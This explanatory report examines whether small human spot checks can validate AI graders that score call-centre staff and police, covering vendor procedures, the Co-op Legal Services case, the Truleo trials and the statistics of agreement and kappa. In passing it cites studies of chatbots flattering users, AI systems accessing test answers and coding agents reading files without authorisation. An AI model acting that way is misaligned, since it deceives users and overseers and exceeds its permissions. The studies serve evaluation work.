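# Are small human spot checks enough to validate AI graders of workers?

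## How employers use and check AI graders

An AI grader is software that scores a worker's conduct from a recording, a transcript or a written message. Its most familiar setting is the call centre, where supervisors have long listened to a few calls and filled in a form on each one. Language models can now fill in the same form for every call at low cost.

Before an employer relies on an AI's grades, someone usually wants to know whether they are right. Vendors tend to recommend a spot check, in which people grade a small set of cases, often a few dozen at most, and count how often the AI gave the same grades. People disagree about how much that count can justify. The answer depends partly on how the employer uses the grades, since the same grade can lead to a chat about phrasing, a smaller bonus or a disciplinary case.

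### From a phone call to a score

AI graders appeal to employers because they can grade every conversation. Manual review often reaches less than 1 per cent of conversations, according to Google Cloud's *Overview* of its grading product, Quality AI; McKinsey's *AI mastery in customer care* puts the figure at under 5 per cent. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells call-centre software called Amazon Connect. Its *Random sampling of contacts for evaluation in Amazon Connect* gives the example of a manager who draws three of each worker's calls from the past week. AWS reports that Empower, a financial company that handles about 10 million calls a year, can now review twenty times as many calls as before.

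Software first turns a recording into a transcript, and many graders then work from the text alone. Genesys, another maker of call-centre software, explains in its guide *AI scoring best practices* that its grader uses only the transcript and the evaluation form, with no access to time stamps, call duration or tone of voice. Yet the guide's sample form has a criterion about silences longer than 15 seconds, which a grader without time stamps has no obvious way to measure. In a longer, apparently newer version of the guide, the instructions for that criterion don't mention the 15 seconds and require only that the agent tell the customer about the hold.

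The employer then writes the criteria, the items on the grading list, in ordinary language. According to Google Cloud's *Quality AI basics*, each criterion in Google's product consists of a question, instructions for interpreting it, the permitted answers and the points for each answer. Genesys advises employers to ask about observable words rather than attitude. Instead of "Was the agent empathetic?", it recommends asking whether the agent acknowledged the customer's issue with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I understand". Such an acknowledgement is much easier to find in a transcript than empathy, but it is also narrower.

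Vendors differ in how they treat subjective questions. AWS's *Evaluate performance using generative AI* warns against highly subjective ones, such as whether the agent was attentive, but Google Cloud's *Quality AI best practices* includes "Did the agent exhibit empathy towards the customer?" as a sample question. Software from Solidroad, a smaller vendor, grades empathy from 0 to 5, and the company's *Scorecard best practices* gives model phrases for poor, average and strong performance.

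The model then answers every question on the form. AWS's version justifies each answer and cites the supporting parts of the transcript. The answers are then added up into a score. Google Cloud's worked example has ten yes-or-no questions worth one point each. A call gets seven answers of "yes", two of "no" and one "not applicable", which is excluded, so it scores 7 out of 9, or 78 per cent. If one of the two "no" answers was a mistake, the correct score was 8 out of 9, or 89 per cent, so a single wrong grade on a form this short moves the score by 11 percentage points. A wrong grade can have a much larger effect in Solidroad, which lets employers mark a criterion so that failing it sets the score for the whole call to zero, and recommends this for compliance rules.

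Finally, the software averages an agent's scores over a period and shows the result to a manager. By then, a person may or may not have looked at any individual grade. In Google's product, a manager can overrule an answer, and the software then recalculates the score and keeps the corrected answer as an example for improving the model. But since December 2024, Amazon Connect has also let employers have the AI fill in and submit evaluations of any or all calls by itself, according to AWS's *Amazon Connect Contact Lens now automates agent performance evaluations using generative AI* (2024).

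### The case of Co-op Legal Services

Co-op Legal Services, part of the British retail and funerals group Co-op, advises people on probate, wills and estates. On 8 October 2026 The Guardian reported that the company was using an OpenAI system to record and score calls between staff and customers. The system assesses more than 50 aspects of each call and gives managers pass and fail scores, which they use to analyse how employees perform (Rose, 2026, *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls*). Each call also gets a percentage score. *Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call* (bdnews24.com, 2026) reports that the company had introduced the system for dozens of staff within the previous two months and used it partly to boost sales.

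The Guardian's source, an anonymous employee, called the system "oppressive and dystopian". The employee objected mainly to the constant observation. Some callers are recently bereaved, and staff can spend several hours a day on monitored calls. "It's different from occasionally being listened to for compliance purposes," the employee said. John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union objected instead to the authority such a system acquires, saying, "Unaccountable computer systems should not be people's managers."

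Co-op replied that the tool supports staff and does not make decisions. Caoilionn Hurley, managing director of Co-op Life Services, told reporters that AI let the company review every conversation and so give colleagues better-informed support and coaching (Tech Times UK, *'You Are Being Watched'*, 2026). According to Rose, the company also said that it had received no formal complaints or grievances about the system and that a recent staff survey contained no negative references to it. The lack of complaints is weak evidence either way, because the system was only two months old and covered a few dozen people.

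Although the grader is called a support tool and managers make the decisions, a failing grade may be most of a manager's reason for acting. Co-op did not say in its reply how often its managers listen to the call before they act. Rose and bdnews24.com do not report whether or how Co-op compared the AI's grades with human ones before launch.

Other employers are moving in the same direction. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports that 81.3 per cent of its respondents, who work in British telecoms and finance call centres, have their voices constantly recorded. In 500 American restaurants, Burger King is piloting a headset assistant that can detect words such as "please" and "thank you". The company told reporters that it wants the data for coaching and does not score individuals on set phrases. Teachers at the training company Multiverse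 have complained about AI monitoring of their online classes.

### What a spot check looks like

Genesys gives the most explicit procedure for checking an AI grader. The employer builds a form and has the AI complete it for a set of calls. A human evaluator checks each completed form against the transcript, changes any answer that looks wrong and submits the form. The software then reports agreement (the share of cases on which two graders give the same grade) for each question and for the whole form. If the evaluator keeps the AI's answer to a question on 23 of 25 calls, agreement on that question is 92 per cent. Where agreement is low, the employer rewords the question or its instructions and repeats the test.

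The longer version of Genesys's guide, on what appears to be a test copy of the company's help site, sets the minimum at 25 interactions. A companion page on the same site, *What is the agreement score*, sets the minimum at 20 "to ensure reliable agreement data". That page shows agreement of 80 per cent or more in green, for high, and agreement below 60 per cent in red. Neither page derives its minimum from a calculation.

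In this procedure the human evaluator starts from the AI's answers. Ruiz (2025), a Genesys product manager, confirmed in the forum thread *Feedback Wanted* that the company would calculate the rate from how often users change the AI's selections. An evaluator who skims and changes nothing therefore produces perfect agreement. Kaizo, which sells competing software, by contrast tells employers in *How to Validate AI QA Scoring* to have at least two reviewers grade every conversation without seeing the AI's answers or each other's. The reviewers settle their differences before anyone compares their answers with the AI's. Their agreed answer becomes the reference grade, the human grade treated as correct when the AI is checked.

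Recommended sample sizes vary a good deal. Hyperbound's *How to Test Scorecards with Transcripts* suggests testing two to four transcripts before launch: a great call, one or two average ones and a poor one. This tests whether the form behaves sensibly, but the sample is too small to estimate an error rate. Solidroad recommends roughly 90 per cent agreement with human reviewers before a form goes live but does not say how many conversations to check. Kaizo recommends 60 to 100, plus a separate set of known failures for rules that agents rarely break. Kaizo's *Shadow Scoring* also describes a longer trial, usually four to eight weeks, during which the AI grades live conversations alongside human reviewers and its scores have no consequences.

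Google Cloud asks for more human grading than any of these, at least 100 example conversations per question and 40 per possible answer. Employers use these examples to calibrate the model to what they mean by each answer. To check the model's grades, an employer would need more human-graded calls that weren't used for calibration. Google also recommends having several people grade the same conversations and measuring their consistency with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. Google's minimum kappa is 0.2, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

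Judging by vendors' instructions, the typical spot check covers 20 to 100 conversations, takes place before launch and produces a percentage. Some checks are smaller. The validation of TrustStat, an AI grader for police work, used ten videos. It is much harder to establish what employers actually do. Most appear to publish nothing about how they checked their graders, though this is an impression rather than a count. Published accuracy figures tend to resemble the one in McKinsey's article, where an unnamed financial company achieved "more than 90 percent accuracy across key quality parameters". Kaizo complains that very few vendors disclose the method behind such figures, including which conversations they used and who decided the correct answers. Kaizo uses this complaint to sell a product, but readers do need those details to interpret "90 per cent".

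### A running example

Suppose a call centre has 200 agents who together take 10,000 calls a month, and it uses an AI to grade every call. One of the many criteria on its grading form is "the agent did not mislead the customer". Suppose agents break this criterion on 4 per cent of calls, and the AI catches 90 per cent of the violations and passes 90 per cent of the calls that comply.

Of the month's 10,000 calls, 400 (4 per cent) contain violations. The AI catches 360 of these and misses 40. The other 9,600 calls comply, and the AI passes 8,640 of them and wrongly flags 960.

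| | AI says the agent broke the criterion | AI passes the call | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Agent broke the criterion** | 360 correct flags | 40 missed violations | 400 |
| **Agent complied** | 960 false flags | 8,640 correct passes | 9,600 |
| **Total** | 1,320 | 8,680 | 10,000 |

A flag is an AI grade that marks a worker as having broken a criterion. The AI issues 1,320 flags in the month. Of these, 960 are false flags, meaning the worker's conduct did not break the criterion. The AI also passes 40 real breaches, which are called missed violations.

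The base rate is the share of all cases in which the agent actually broke the criterion, here 400 out of 10,000, or 4 per cent. It describes the agents' conduct and would be the same if the call centre had no AI grader.

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, so it uses only the left-hand column of the table. Of the 1,320 flags, 360 are correct, or about 27 per cent. Agreement uses the whole table. If human graders judged every call correctly, the AI would agree with them on the 360 correct flags and the 8,640 correct passes, or 9,000 of the 10,000 calls (90 per cent).

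### Where people disagree

People take four positions on whether a spot check justifies acting on an AI's grades. Some think a small check is enough for most uses, especially coaching, where a wrong grade is easy to correct. Others think a few dozen cases prove too little, because the true error rate could still fall anywhere in a wide range and the sample may contain hardly any real violations. A third group thinks matching human graders is the wrong test at any sample size, since human grades can be inconsistent or measure the wrong thing. A fourth thinks limits on how employers use the grades, and a real chance to contest them, protect workers more than accuracy does, because workers are harmed by the errors that remain.

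## The case that a small check is enough

People who defend small checks argue that a short comparison with human grades can rule out a bad AI grader, and that a grader that isn't bad already improves on what most workplaces have. Checking thirty calls can't establish the grader's exact error rate, but their argument doesn't require it. Vendors and quality managers base this argument mainly on the weakness of manual review. Researchers who build AI evaluations make a version of it when they report that a model agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other.

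### Finding a broken grader

Some faults in an AI grader affect a large share of calls, so they show up quickly in a small check. For example, an employer may have worded a question so vaguely that the grader interprets it differently from everyone else. Or the grader may lack information it needs, such as the time stamps for measuring a long silence.

If a grader is wrong on 20 per cent of calls, the chance that it gets 30 randomly chosen calls all right is 0.8^30, or about 0.1 per cent. Someone who checks 30 calls at random therefore has about a 99.9 per cent chance of seeing at least one error. With ten calls, the chance is still about 89 per cent.

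One error is a poor reason to reject a grader, though, because good graders make errors too. An employer therefore needs a pass mark, such as the 90 per cent agreement that Solidroad recommends, which would allow up to three errors in 30 calls.

| Grader's true error rate | Chance of at least one error in 30 calls | Chance of four or more errors (a fail) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 79% | 6% |
| 10% | 96% | 35% |
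| 20% | 99.9% | 88% |
| 40% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With this pass mark, a check of 30 calls almost always stops a grader that is wrong on 40 per cent of calls and usually stops one that is wrong on 20 per cent. It is much worse at telling a 5 per cent error rate from a 10 per cent one.

Failures of this size do occur. Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (2026) reports that in one out of four cases, AI models could not identify basic details such as whether an officer handcuffed someone or drew a gun. A grader with that error rate would fail the 30-case check about 96 per cent of the time.

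A check of just 20 replies also exposed a poor grader in *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tested chatbots for behaviour such as flattering users. The study used AI models to decide whether each chatbot reply broke a written rule, much as a workplace grader judges an employee's call. One rule forbade "engagement hooks", tactics that keep a conversation going for longer than the user needs. On the 20 replies, pairs of human graders agreed with each other about this rule 95 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 agreed with them only 57.5 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.18, not far above chance. The full benchmark was consistent with this result, as GPT-5.4 flagged 79.3 per cent of replies under this rule, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 49.3 per cent.

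The remedy may also be cheap, since "most disagreement traces back to a vague criterion", according to Kaizo's *How Accurate Is AI QA?*

This argument applies to errors that are common across calls. If a grader fails only on rare violations, 30 random calls may include none of those violations.

### Every call instead of a handful

Defenders of AI grading compare it with the human review it replaces. Kaizo argues that a reviewer who reads 2 per cent of conversations "still knows nothing about the other 98%", however good the reviewer's judgement.

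In the call centre from the running example, each agent takes 50 calls a month. Suppose a supervisor listens to three of each agent's calls, chosen at random. That is 6 per cent, which is more than McKinsey estimates manual review usually covers. Suppose also that one agent misleads customers on five of the 50 calls. Even if the supervisor never misjudges a call, there is a 72 per cent chance that the sample includes none of those five. If it includes one, the agent appears to mislead a third of all customers.

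If the AI, which is right 90 per cent of the time, grades all 50 calls, the agent who misled five customers gets nine flags on average, about half of them false. A colleague who misled nobody gets five on average, all false. The counts vary by chance, but the first agent gets more flags than the second in about 88 per cent of months. A supervisor who hears three calls from each can tell them apart in only 28 per cent of months.

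So a fairly inaccurate grader that covers everything can beat a perfect one that covers very little. This assumes that the AI's mistakes are random. If the AI keeps misreading one agent's accent, grading more of that agent's calls only repeats the mistake.

Real supervisors may do worse than the one in this example, because they don't always choose calls at random. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, described the same problem in policing to the crime data analyst Jeff Asher in *Policing in the Age of AI with Ian Adams*. An hour of body-camera footage takes at least an hour to review properly. Adams said a busy sergeant who must review five videos a week will probably not pick the six-hour standoff. Some police agencies have tried to impose random selection, with mixed success.

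Grading every call removes sampling error but not the grader's own error, so an AI that grades every call can estimate the overall violation rate less accurately than supervisors who grade a small sample. In the running example, supervisors hear three calls from each of 200 agents, or 600 in all. If they grade those calls correctly, their estimate will usually fall within about 1.5 percentage points of the true rate of 4 per cent. The AI grades all 10,000 calls and flags 13.2 per cent of them. Kaizo's stronger claim, that a slightly less accurate score on every conversation reveals far more about a whole operation than a perfect score on a 2 per cent slice, can therefore be wrong. Grading every call does help with comparing agents and finding the calls that someone ought to hear.

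### As good as another human grader

Many employers accept a grade from any trained supervisor, even though supervisors sometimes disagree. If an AI agrees with supervisors as often as they agree with each other, its grades arguably should not need more proof than a new supervisor's.

Kaizo strengthens the argument with the premise that each business defines quality for itself, so accuracy means "agreement with a calibrated human standard, not agreement with some abstract truth". If so, comparing the AI with a company's best reviewers fully measures its accuracy. The premise is plausible for courtesy or tone, but less so for a criterion such as "the agent did not mislead the customer", because what the agent said about a fee was either true or false, whatever the reviewers think.

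Two recent studies found the parity between AI and human graders that this argument relies on, though neither concerned workers. In Huang and colleagues' study, two people from a group of six graded each of 90 chatbot replies. The human pairs agreed on 88.9 per cent of replies (kappa 0.76). Claude Opus 4.6, the AI grader, agreed with the individual humans 86.7 per cent of the time (kappa 0.71). The team concluded that the AI was "approximately as consistent with human annotators as human annotators are with each other".

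The same team then ran a larger study to see whether this held for each rule separately. It covered 180 new replies, 20 for each of nine rules. Overall, Claude Opus 4.6 was a little further behind, with a kappa of 0.65 against 0.73 between humans. The results for single rules varied much more:

| Rule the chatbot should not break | Agreement between two humans | Agreement between AI and humans |
|---|---:|---:|
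| Expressing emotions of its own | 85.0% | 92.5% |
| Inventing personal details | 95.0% | 97.5% |
| Deferring to the user's mistakes | 80.0% | 70.0% |
| Flattering the user | 90.0% | 70.0% |

For the first two rules in the table, the AI was at least as good as another human. It was clearly worse for flattery, even though people agreed on flattery fairly easily. The grader had to judge whether praise went beyond what the user's message warranted, which is similar to judging tone and empathy, as many call-centre forms require. An employer who looked only at overall agreement would miss this difference. With only twenty replies per rule, the individual percentages are also rough.

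The other study, *CLARA* (Xie, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), used ten discussions among groups of learners. Two or three education researchers and an AI model, GPT-4.1, independently scored each discussion from 0 to 100 on seven aspects of collaboration. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle numerical scores and missing grades. Alpha was 0.637 among the humans and 0.639 with the AI added, so the AI agreed with the researchers about as well as they agreed with each other. The AI's score typically differed from a human's by 8.8 points, compared with 10.3 points between two humans.

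These figures are uncertain because they come from only ten discussions. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the human alpha, meaning the range of true values that fit the sample, ran from 0.452 to 0.760. Parity with the experts also means little where they could not agree with each other. Their agreement on "compatibility", or how well the members' working styles fitted together, was no better than chance. The AI's scores were closer to the experts' than the experts' were to each other, but they varied only about half as much. A grader that gave every group the same middling score would look good by this measure of closeness, because its scores would never be very far from any expert's.

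A grader's mistakes also affect more calls when that grader replaces all the others than when it is added to them. If one of ten supervisors has an odd idea of what counts as rude, it affects about a tenth of the grades, but an AI that replaces all ten would apply the same idea to every call.

### Coaching can absorb mistakes

In the running example, only 27 per cent of the AI's flags are correct. That would be alarming if each flag led to a warning, but it may be good enough for deciding which calls a supervisor should hear.

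Suppose again that supervisors have time for 600 calls a month. If they choose at random, they will find about 24 calls in which an agent misled a customer. If they choose from the AI's flags, they will find about 164, nearly seven times as many. They will still spend most of their time on calls where the agent did nothing wrong. Improving the AI would help further, but even this version is well worth using.

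In *Artificial intelligence in police research*, researchers who compared human coding of police videos with TrustStat's scores similarly recommend using such tools as "a first pass" to find patterns that deserve a closer look.

Mistakes in coaching are also fairly easy to correct. If a supervisor suggests that an agent explain fees more clearly, but the agent already did, they can check the transcript together and drop the matter. The agent loses a few minutes and may be annoyed. Kaizo recommends linking every score to the transcript lines it is based on and letting agents challenge it.

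This defence assumes that the supervisor listens before saying anything and that the score doesn't reappear in an annual review. If a wrong flag lowers a bonus, the harm is done before anyone looks at the transcript. The argument therefore supports using a lightly checked grader for coaching, but offers almost no support for using its grades in pay or discipline.

### The Truleo trials

Coaching based on AI grades could still achieve nothing. Researchers have tested this in randomised trials with American police, using software from the company Truleo.

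Truleo's software transcribes officers' body-camera audio and grades their language. Adams told Asher that explaining things to members of the public counts as highly professional, while threats, insults and profanity earn a low grade. Officers can see on a dashboard how they did the day before.

Adams, McLean and Alpert (2026) report two trials, whose plans they registered in advance, in *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence*. One was in Aurora, Colorado, where the police department was under a consent decree, a binding agreement to reform under outside oversight. The other was in Richland County, South Carolina, where the sheriff's department had no such oversight. A Stirm Group press release, *Study*, gives the samples as 220 officers in Aurora and 180 deputies in Richland County.

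The researchers randomly assigned officers to three groups. A control group carried on as usual, a second group received Truleo's feedback directly, and a third received it through their supervisors.

Adams and colleagues call the results "mixed but positive". In Aurora, interactions with substandard professionalism fell significantly. The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras* describes an earlier summary of the research, which reported a 57 per cent fall in profanity, insults, threats and other inappropriate language over six months. In Richland County, highly professional interactions rose significantly, by 82 per cent according to the press release. Neither department is reported to have improved significantly on both measures.

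Adams told Asher that feedback given directly to officers did more to increase highly professional behaviour, while feedback given through a supervisor did more to reduce bad behaviour. This is encouraging for employers who want to use AI grades for coaching, because officers in one of the two groups improved by looking at their own results.

But the reported outcomes are professionalism ratings that appear to be Truleo's own. If officers learn which words the software rewards, their scores will rise whether or not they treat people better. In NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos*, Adams said that Truleo gave credit for explanations of more than 25 words and that some officers admitted adjusting what they said to meet its criteria. In Arnold Ventures' *Can AI Improve the Use of Police Body-Worn Cameras?*, Michael White, who led separate trials in Arizona, also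 said that officers knew what to say to earn the software's automatic email of praise.

Neither researcher was very troubled by this. Adams asked whether it matters that an officer has had no "true change of heart" if the officer now behaves as the department wants. White pointed to research suggesting that encounters are less likely to escalate when officers explain more and listen more. They have a point when the wording itself is the improvement, since a driver is better off not being sworn at, whatever the officer's motive. But an explanation doesn't become clearer just because it is longer than 25 words. Finding out whether drivers understood it or felt better treated would take data on outcomes, which Truleo's scores don't provide.

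Arnold Ventures' *A Process and Outcome Evaluation of Automated Body-Worn Camera Review Technology* lists the planned outcomes for the Arizona research. They include Truleo's professionalism and risk scores, but also stops, searches, arrests, citations, use of force, complaints and injuries. The foundation funded the research and discloses that it has also given money to Truleo. The plan covered three agencies, but the results in *AI, body-worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* come from two of them, the Apache Junction and Casa Grande police departments, which together had just under 100 officers. The researchers randomly gave some officers Truleo for six months and compared them with the rest.

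In both departments, officers with Truleo were more likely to earn its "High Professionalism" rating, but the differences were not statistically significant. The trial had so few officers that it could easily have missed a moderate effect, and it doesn't confirm the large effect from Richland County.

Use of force is the more interesting result, because an officer can't reduce it by learning Truleo's vocabulary. It fell significantly in Apache Junction and in some analyses that combined the two departments. The combined results were sensitive to corrections for multiple comparisons, which guard against finding an effect by luck after testing many outcomes. If Truleo had no effect and the researchers ran 12 independent tests, one for each of six outcomes in each department, they would have a 46 per cent chance of at least one "significant" result. The published summary reports no significant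 change in complaints, stops, arrests or citations.

So the trials provide fairly good evidence that feedback from an AI grader can change how people talk at work, and weak evidence that it changes anything else. They also compared officers with and without the grader, so they measured the effect of the feedback, not the accuracy of the grades. Average conduct can improve even if the software grades some officers unfairly. For example, an officer who explains a traffic stop clearly in 20 words gets no credit under the 25-word rule.

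## The case that a few dozen cases prove too little

Critics of small checks mostly accept that 30 calls can expose a terrible AI grader. They object when a grader passes the check and the employer then quotes "90 per cent agreement" as if it had measured the software's accuracy. A figure from 50 calls has a wide margin of error. For a criterion that agents rarely break, it may provide almost no evidence about whether the AI can spot a violation.

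Researchers who use AI models as graders have the same habit. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, describes the usual practice as ad hoc: experts grade a convenience sample, and if the AI's agreement with them clears a chosen threshold, the AI takes over the grading. According to Kim, researchers don't typically justify the size of the sample.

The calculations below assume that the human grade is always correct, which favours the spot check.

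### What 45 out of 50 means

Suppose an employer draws 50 calls at random and the AI agrees with the reference grade on 45 of them. A different random 50 might have produced 42 or 48. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of true agreement rates that fit the result. If many employers ran such checks and each calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true rate for the grader being checked.

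The Wilson method works well for calculating the interval from a small sample. With k agreements in n calls, the middle of the interval is (k + 1.92) / (n + 3.84). For 45 agreements in 50 calls, that is 46.92 / 53.84, or 87.1 per cent. The distance from the middle to either end is 1.96 × √(k(n − k)/n + 0.96) / (n + 3.84), or 8.5 percentage points. The true agreement could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 96 per cent. At the bottom of that range, the AI makes about five times as many mistakes as at the top.

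| Calls checked | Calls on which the AI agrees | 95% confidence interval for true agreement |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 18 | 70% to 97% |
| 30 | 27 | 74% to 97% |
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% |
| 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 93% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88% to 92% |

Extra calls help less and less, because halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many.

Many people learn a simpler formula, which puts the same margin on each side of the observed percentage. It works well for thousands of cases. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated evaluations of AI models and found that it usually understates the uncertainty in small samples. Even with 100 cases, its 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 per cent of the time. They recommend the Wilson method or a Bayesian alternative.

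The simpler formula fails when the AI makes no mistakes in the check, because it gives a margin of zero even though a perfect score on 30 calls doesn't prove that the grader is perfect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, deal with the same problem in small drug trials where no patient suffers a side effect. They ask how high the true rate could be before a clean result would be surprising. If an AI is wrong on 9.5 per cent of calls, the chance of 30 correct grades in a row is 0.905^30, or about 5 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, a clean check of 30 calls therefore rules out error rates above about 9.5 per cent, and a clean check of 50 calls rules out rates above about 5.8 per cent. In the call centre from the running example, with its 10,000 calls a month, an error rate of 5.8 per cent would still mean about 580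 wrong grades a month on a single criterion.

### Fifty calls, two violations

The overall error rate is also the wrong measure for many purposes. An employer who wants to know how often the AI catches agents misleading customers needs its catch rate (also called recall or sensitivity), which is the share of real violations that it flags. Only calls with a violation provide evidence about this rate.

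In the running example, agents mislead customers on 4 per cent of calls. A random sample of 50 calls contains two violations on average, but 13 per cent of such samples contain none (0.96^50). With 25 calls, the minimum Genesys sets, 36 per cent of samples contain none.

If the sample has only two violations, an AI that catches half of all violations would catch both a quarter of the time, and the employer might then report that it caught 100 per cent. By Carter and Woolson's formula, catching two out of two is compatible with missing up to 78 per cent of violations.

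An employer needs 50 violations to measure the catch rate as precisely as the 50-call check measured agreement. At a base rate of 4 per cent, it would have to grade about 1,250 random calls to find that many, unless it looked for calls likely to contain violations. Anglin (2026) shows in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* that if software catches 88 per cent of 300 known instances, the 95 per cent interval for its catch rate runs from 84 to 91 per cent. With 30 instances, the interval runs from 72 to 96 per cent.

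Agreement rates hide this lack of evidence. A grader that passes every call without analysing it would agree with perfect human graders on 96 per cent of calls, because agents complied on that many. The AI in the running example catches nine violations in ten, but its agreement rate is only 90 per cent. Because violations are so rare, an employer who checks 50 random calls and requires at least 90 per cent agreement would approve the grader that passes everything about 99 per cent of the time, and the AI about 62 per cent of the time.

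Real AI graders can be barely more accurate than one that passes everything. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes AI scanners that read transcripts of other AI systems taking tests and look for signs that a system had access to the answers. People graded 298 of the transcripts and found 32 clear violations. A scanner built on GPT-5.4 was right on 89 per cent of the transcripts but caught only 17 of the 32 violations. One built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 90 per cent and caught 15. A scanner that passed every transcript would have been right on 89 per cent. Even with nearly 300 human grades, the GPT-5.4 scanner's catch rate remained uncertain, with a Wilson interval from 36 to 69 per cent.

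Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, found a similar gap when they compared AI models directly with people. They used 348 pairs of English sentences in which one sentence was supposed to sound more natural. About 20 people had judged each pair, and for 19 pairs, no more than half of them preferred the intended sentence, so the official answer was doubtful. Tang and Qu asked three AI models to choose too, then checked how often each model agreed with the human majority and how many of the doubtful pairs it exposed.

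| Who chose between the sentences | Agreement with the majority of other people | Share of doubtful pairs caught |
|---|---:|---:|
| One person | 87% | 47% |
| Majority of five people | 93% | 44% |
| Three AI models, each on its own | 94% to 95% | 9% to 20% |

Judged on agreement alone, any of the models would have seemed good enough to replace the people. The models did so well because they nearly always chose the official answer, which was nearly always right. However, judging whether sentences sound natural is very different from judging an agent's conduct. The models also did better on a similar set in Quebec French, where they caught 38 to 46 per cent of the doubtful pairs. Tang and Qu's own test also had too few rare cases. With 19 doubtful pairs, they could not show that even the best of their AI methods was worse than a panel of three people, because the interval for the difference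 was wide enough to include zero.

### What kappa adds

Cohen's kappa is a partial remedy for the grader that passes everyone. Two graders who hardly ever flag anything will agree on most calls even if they flag at random, and kappa measures how far their agreement exceeds this chance level:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the product of the two graders' flag rates plus the product of their pass rates. In the running example, perfect human graders flag 4 per cent of calls and the AI flags 13.2 per cent. By chance they would both flag a call 0.04 × 0.132 = 0.5 per cent of the time and both pass it 0.96 × 0.868 = 83.3 per cent of the time, so chance agreement is 83.9 per cent. Observed agreement is 90 per cent, so kappa is (90 − 83.9) / (100 − 83.9), or about 0.38. For the grader that passes everyone, chance agreement and observed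 agreement are both 96 per cent, so kappa is 0.

So kappa ranks these two graders correctly. Its value is harder to interpret, because it depends on the base rate as well as on the grader. If agents misled customers on half of all calls, the same AI would have a kappa of 0.80, though it would still grade 90 per cent of violations and 90 per cent of compliant calls correctly.

Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) give a real example from veterinary medicine in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*. Two specialists examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each dog was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs (88 per cent), both saying "yes" to 52 and "no" to one, but kappa was only 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues changed the data to 27 joint "yes" and 26 joint "no" decisions, keeping the total at 53 agreements, kappa rose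 to 0.77.

Rare violations can even make kappa negative. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of AI coding agents that overstep their permissions, compared AI graders with people on several kinds of misconduct. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 for unauthorised file reading. For two kinds of misconduct that hardly ever happened, its kappa was −0.01 and −0.02, although it agreed with people on most cases. The study attributes this to the scarcity of violations, which makes the agreement expected by chance so high that a few disagreements can pull actual agreement below it.

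Such a result is ambiguous. The grader may be useless at finding that kind of misconduct, or it may have had too few chances to show that it can. A small spot check has the same problem, because its kappa can depend on one or two calls. Each of the following results comes from 50 calls with two violations, and in each the AI agrees with the human graders on 45:

| Violations caught | False flags | Agreement | Kappa |
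|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 of 2 | 5 | 90% | 0.41 |
| 1 of 2 | 4 | 90% | 0.24 |
| 0 of 2 | 3 | 90% | −0.05 |

An employer learns more from the raw counts of how many violations the sample contained, how many the AI caught and how many compliant calls it flagged. Kowalska and colleagues recommend something similar, and they report agreement separately for each answer. For the left eyes, agreement was 94 per cent for "yes" and 22 per cent for "no".

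### Fifty criteria

Co-op Legal Services grades more than 50 aspects of each call. Spot-checking a form that long means running more than 50 small checks, one for each criterion, and some weak criteria are likely to pass by chance.

Take a criterion on which the AI's true agreement with human graders is 80 per cent, and a pass mark of 90 per cent. In a 50-call check, the AI needs at least 45 agreements, and it will get them about 5 per cent of the time. That is a small risk for one criterion. But suppose that ten of the 50 criteria are this weak. If their results vary independently, the chance that at least one passes is 39 per cent. Smaller checks are much worse:

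| Calls checked | Chance that one weak criterion passes | Chance that at least one of ten passes |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 21% | 90% |
| 30 | 12% | 73% |
| 50 | 5% | 39% |

Employers usually respond to a low score by rewording the question and testing it again, but this increases the risk because each new test is another chance to pass by luck. Suppose the rewording makes no difference and the employer tests the question up to three times, each time on 20 new calls. A question with a true agreement rate of 80 per cent would then have about a 50 per cent chance of passing at least once.

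An employer who uses the same calls to adjust and test a grader will choose the wording that best fits those calls, and that wording may do worse on others. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports that tools for building AI graders rarely separate the cases used to adjust a grader from those used to test it, although this separation is standard in machine learning.

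Pooling the grades for all the criteria doesn't help, even though it makes the sample look large. With 50 criteria and 50 calls, the AI could get one criterion wrong on every call and still agree with the human on 98 per cent of the 2,500 grades. Agreement can vary widely between criteria. Kim cites work by Kumar and colleagues on 21 aspects of empathic communication, where agreement between experts and AI ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.

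### Fifty calls from five agents

All the intervals so far treat each call as a separate piece of evidence. This is reasonable if 50 calls come from 50 different agents. But a manager running a trial may well use one small team, and 50 calls from five agents provide less evidence.

An AI's mistakes can share a cause, for example when it keeps misreading one agent's accent. A reviewer who checks ten calls from that agent then learns little more than from checking one.

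Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect. When each agent contributes the same number of calls, it is

design effect = 1 + (calls per agent − 1) × within-agent correlation

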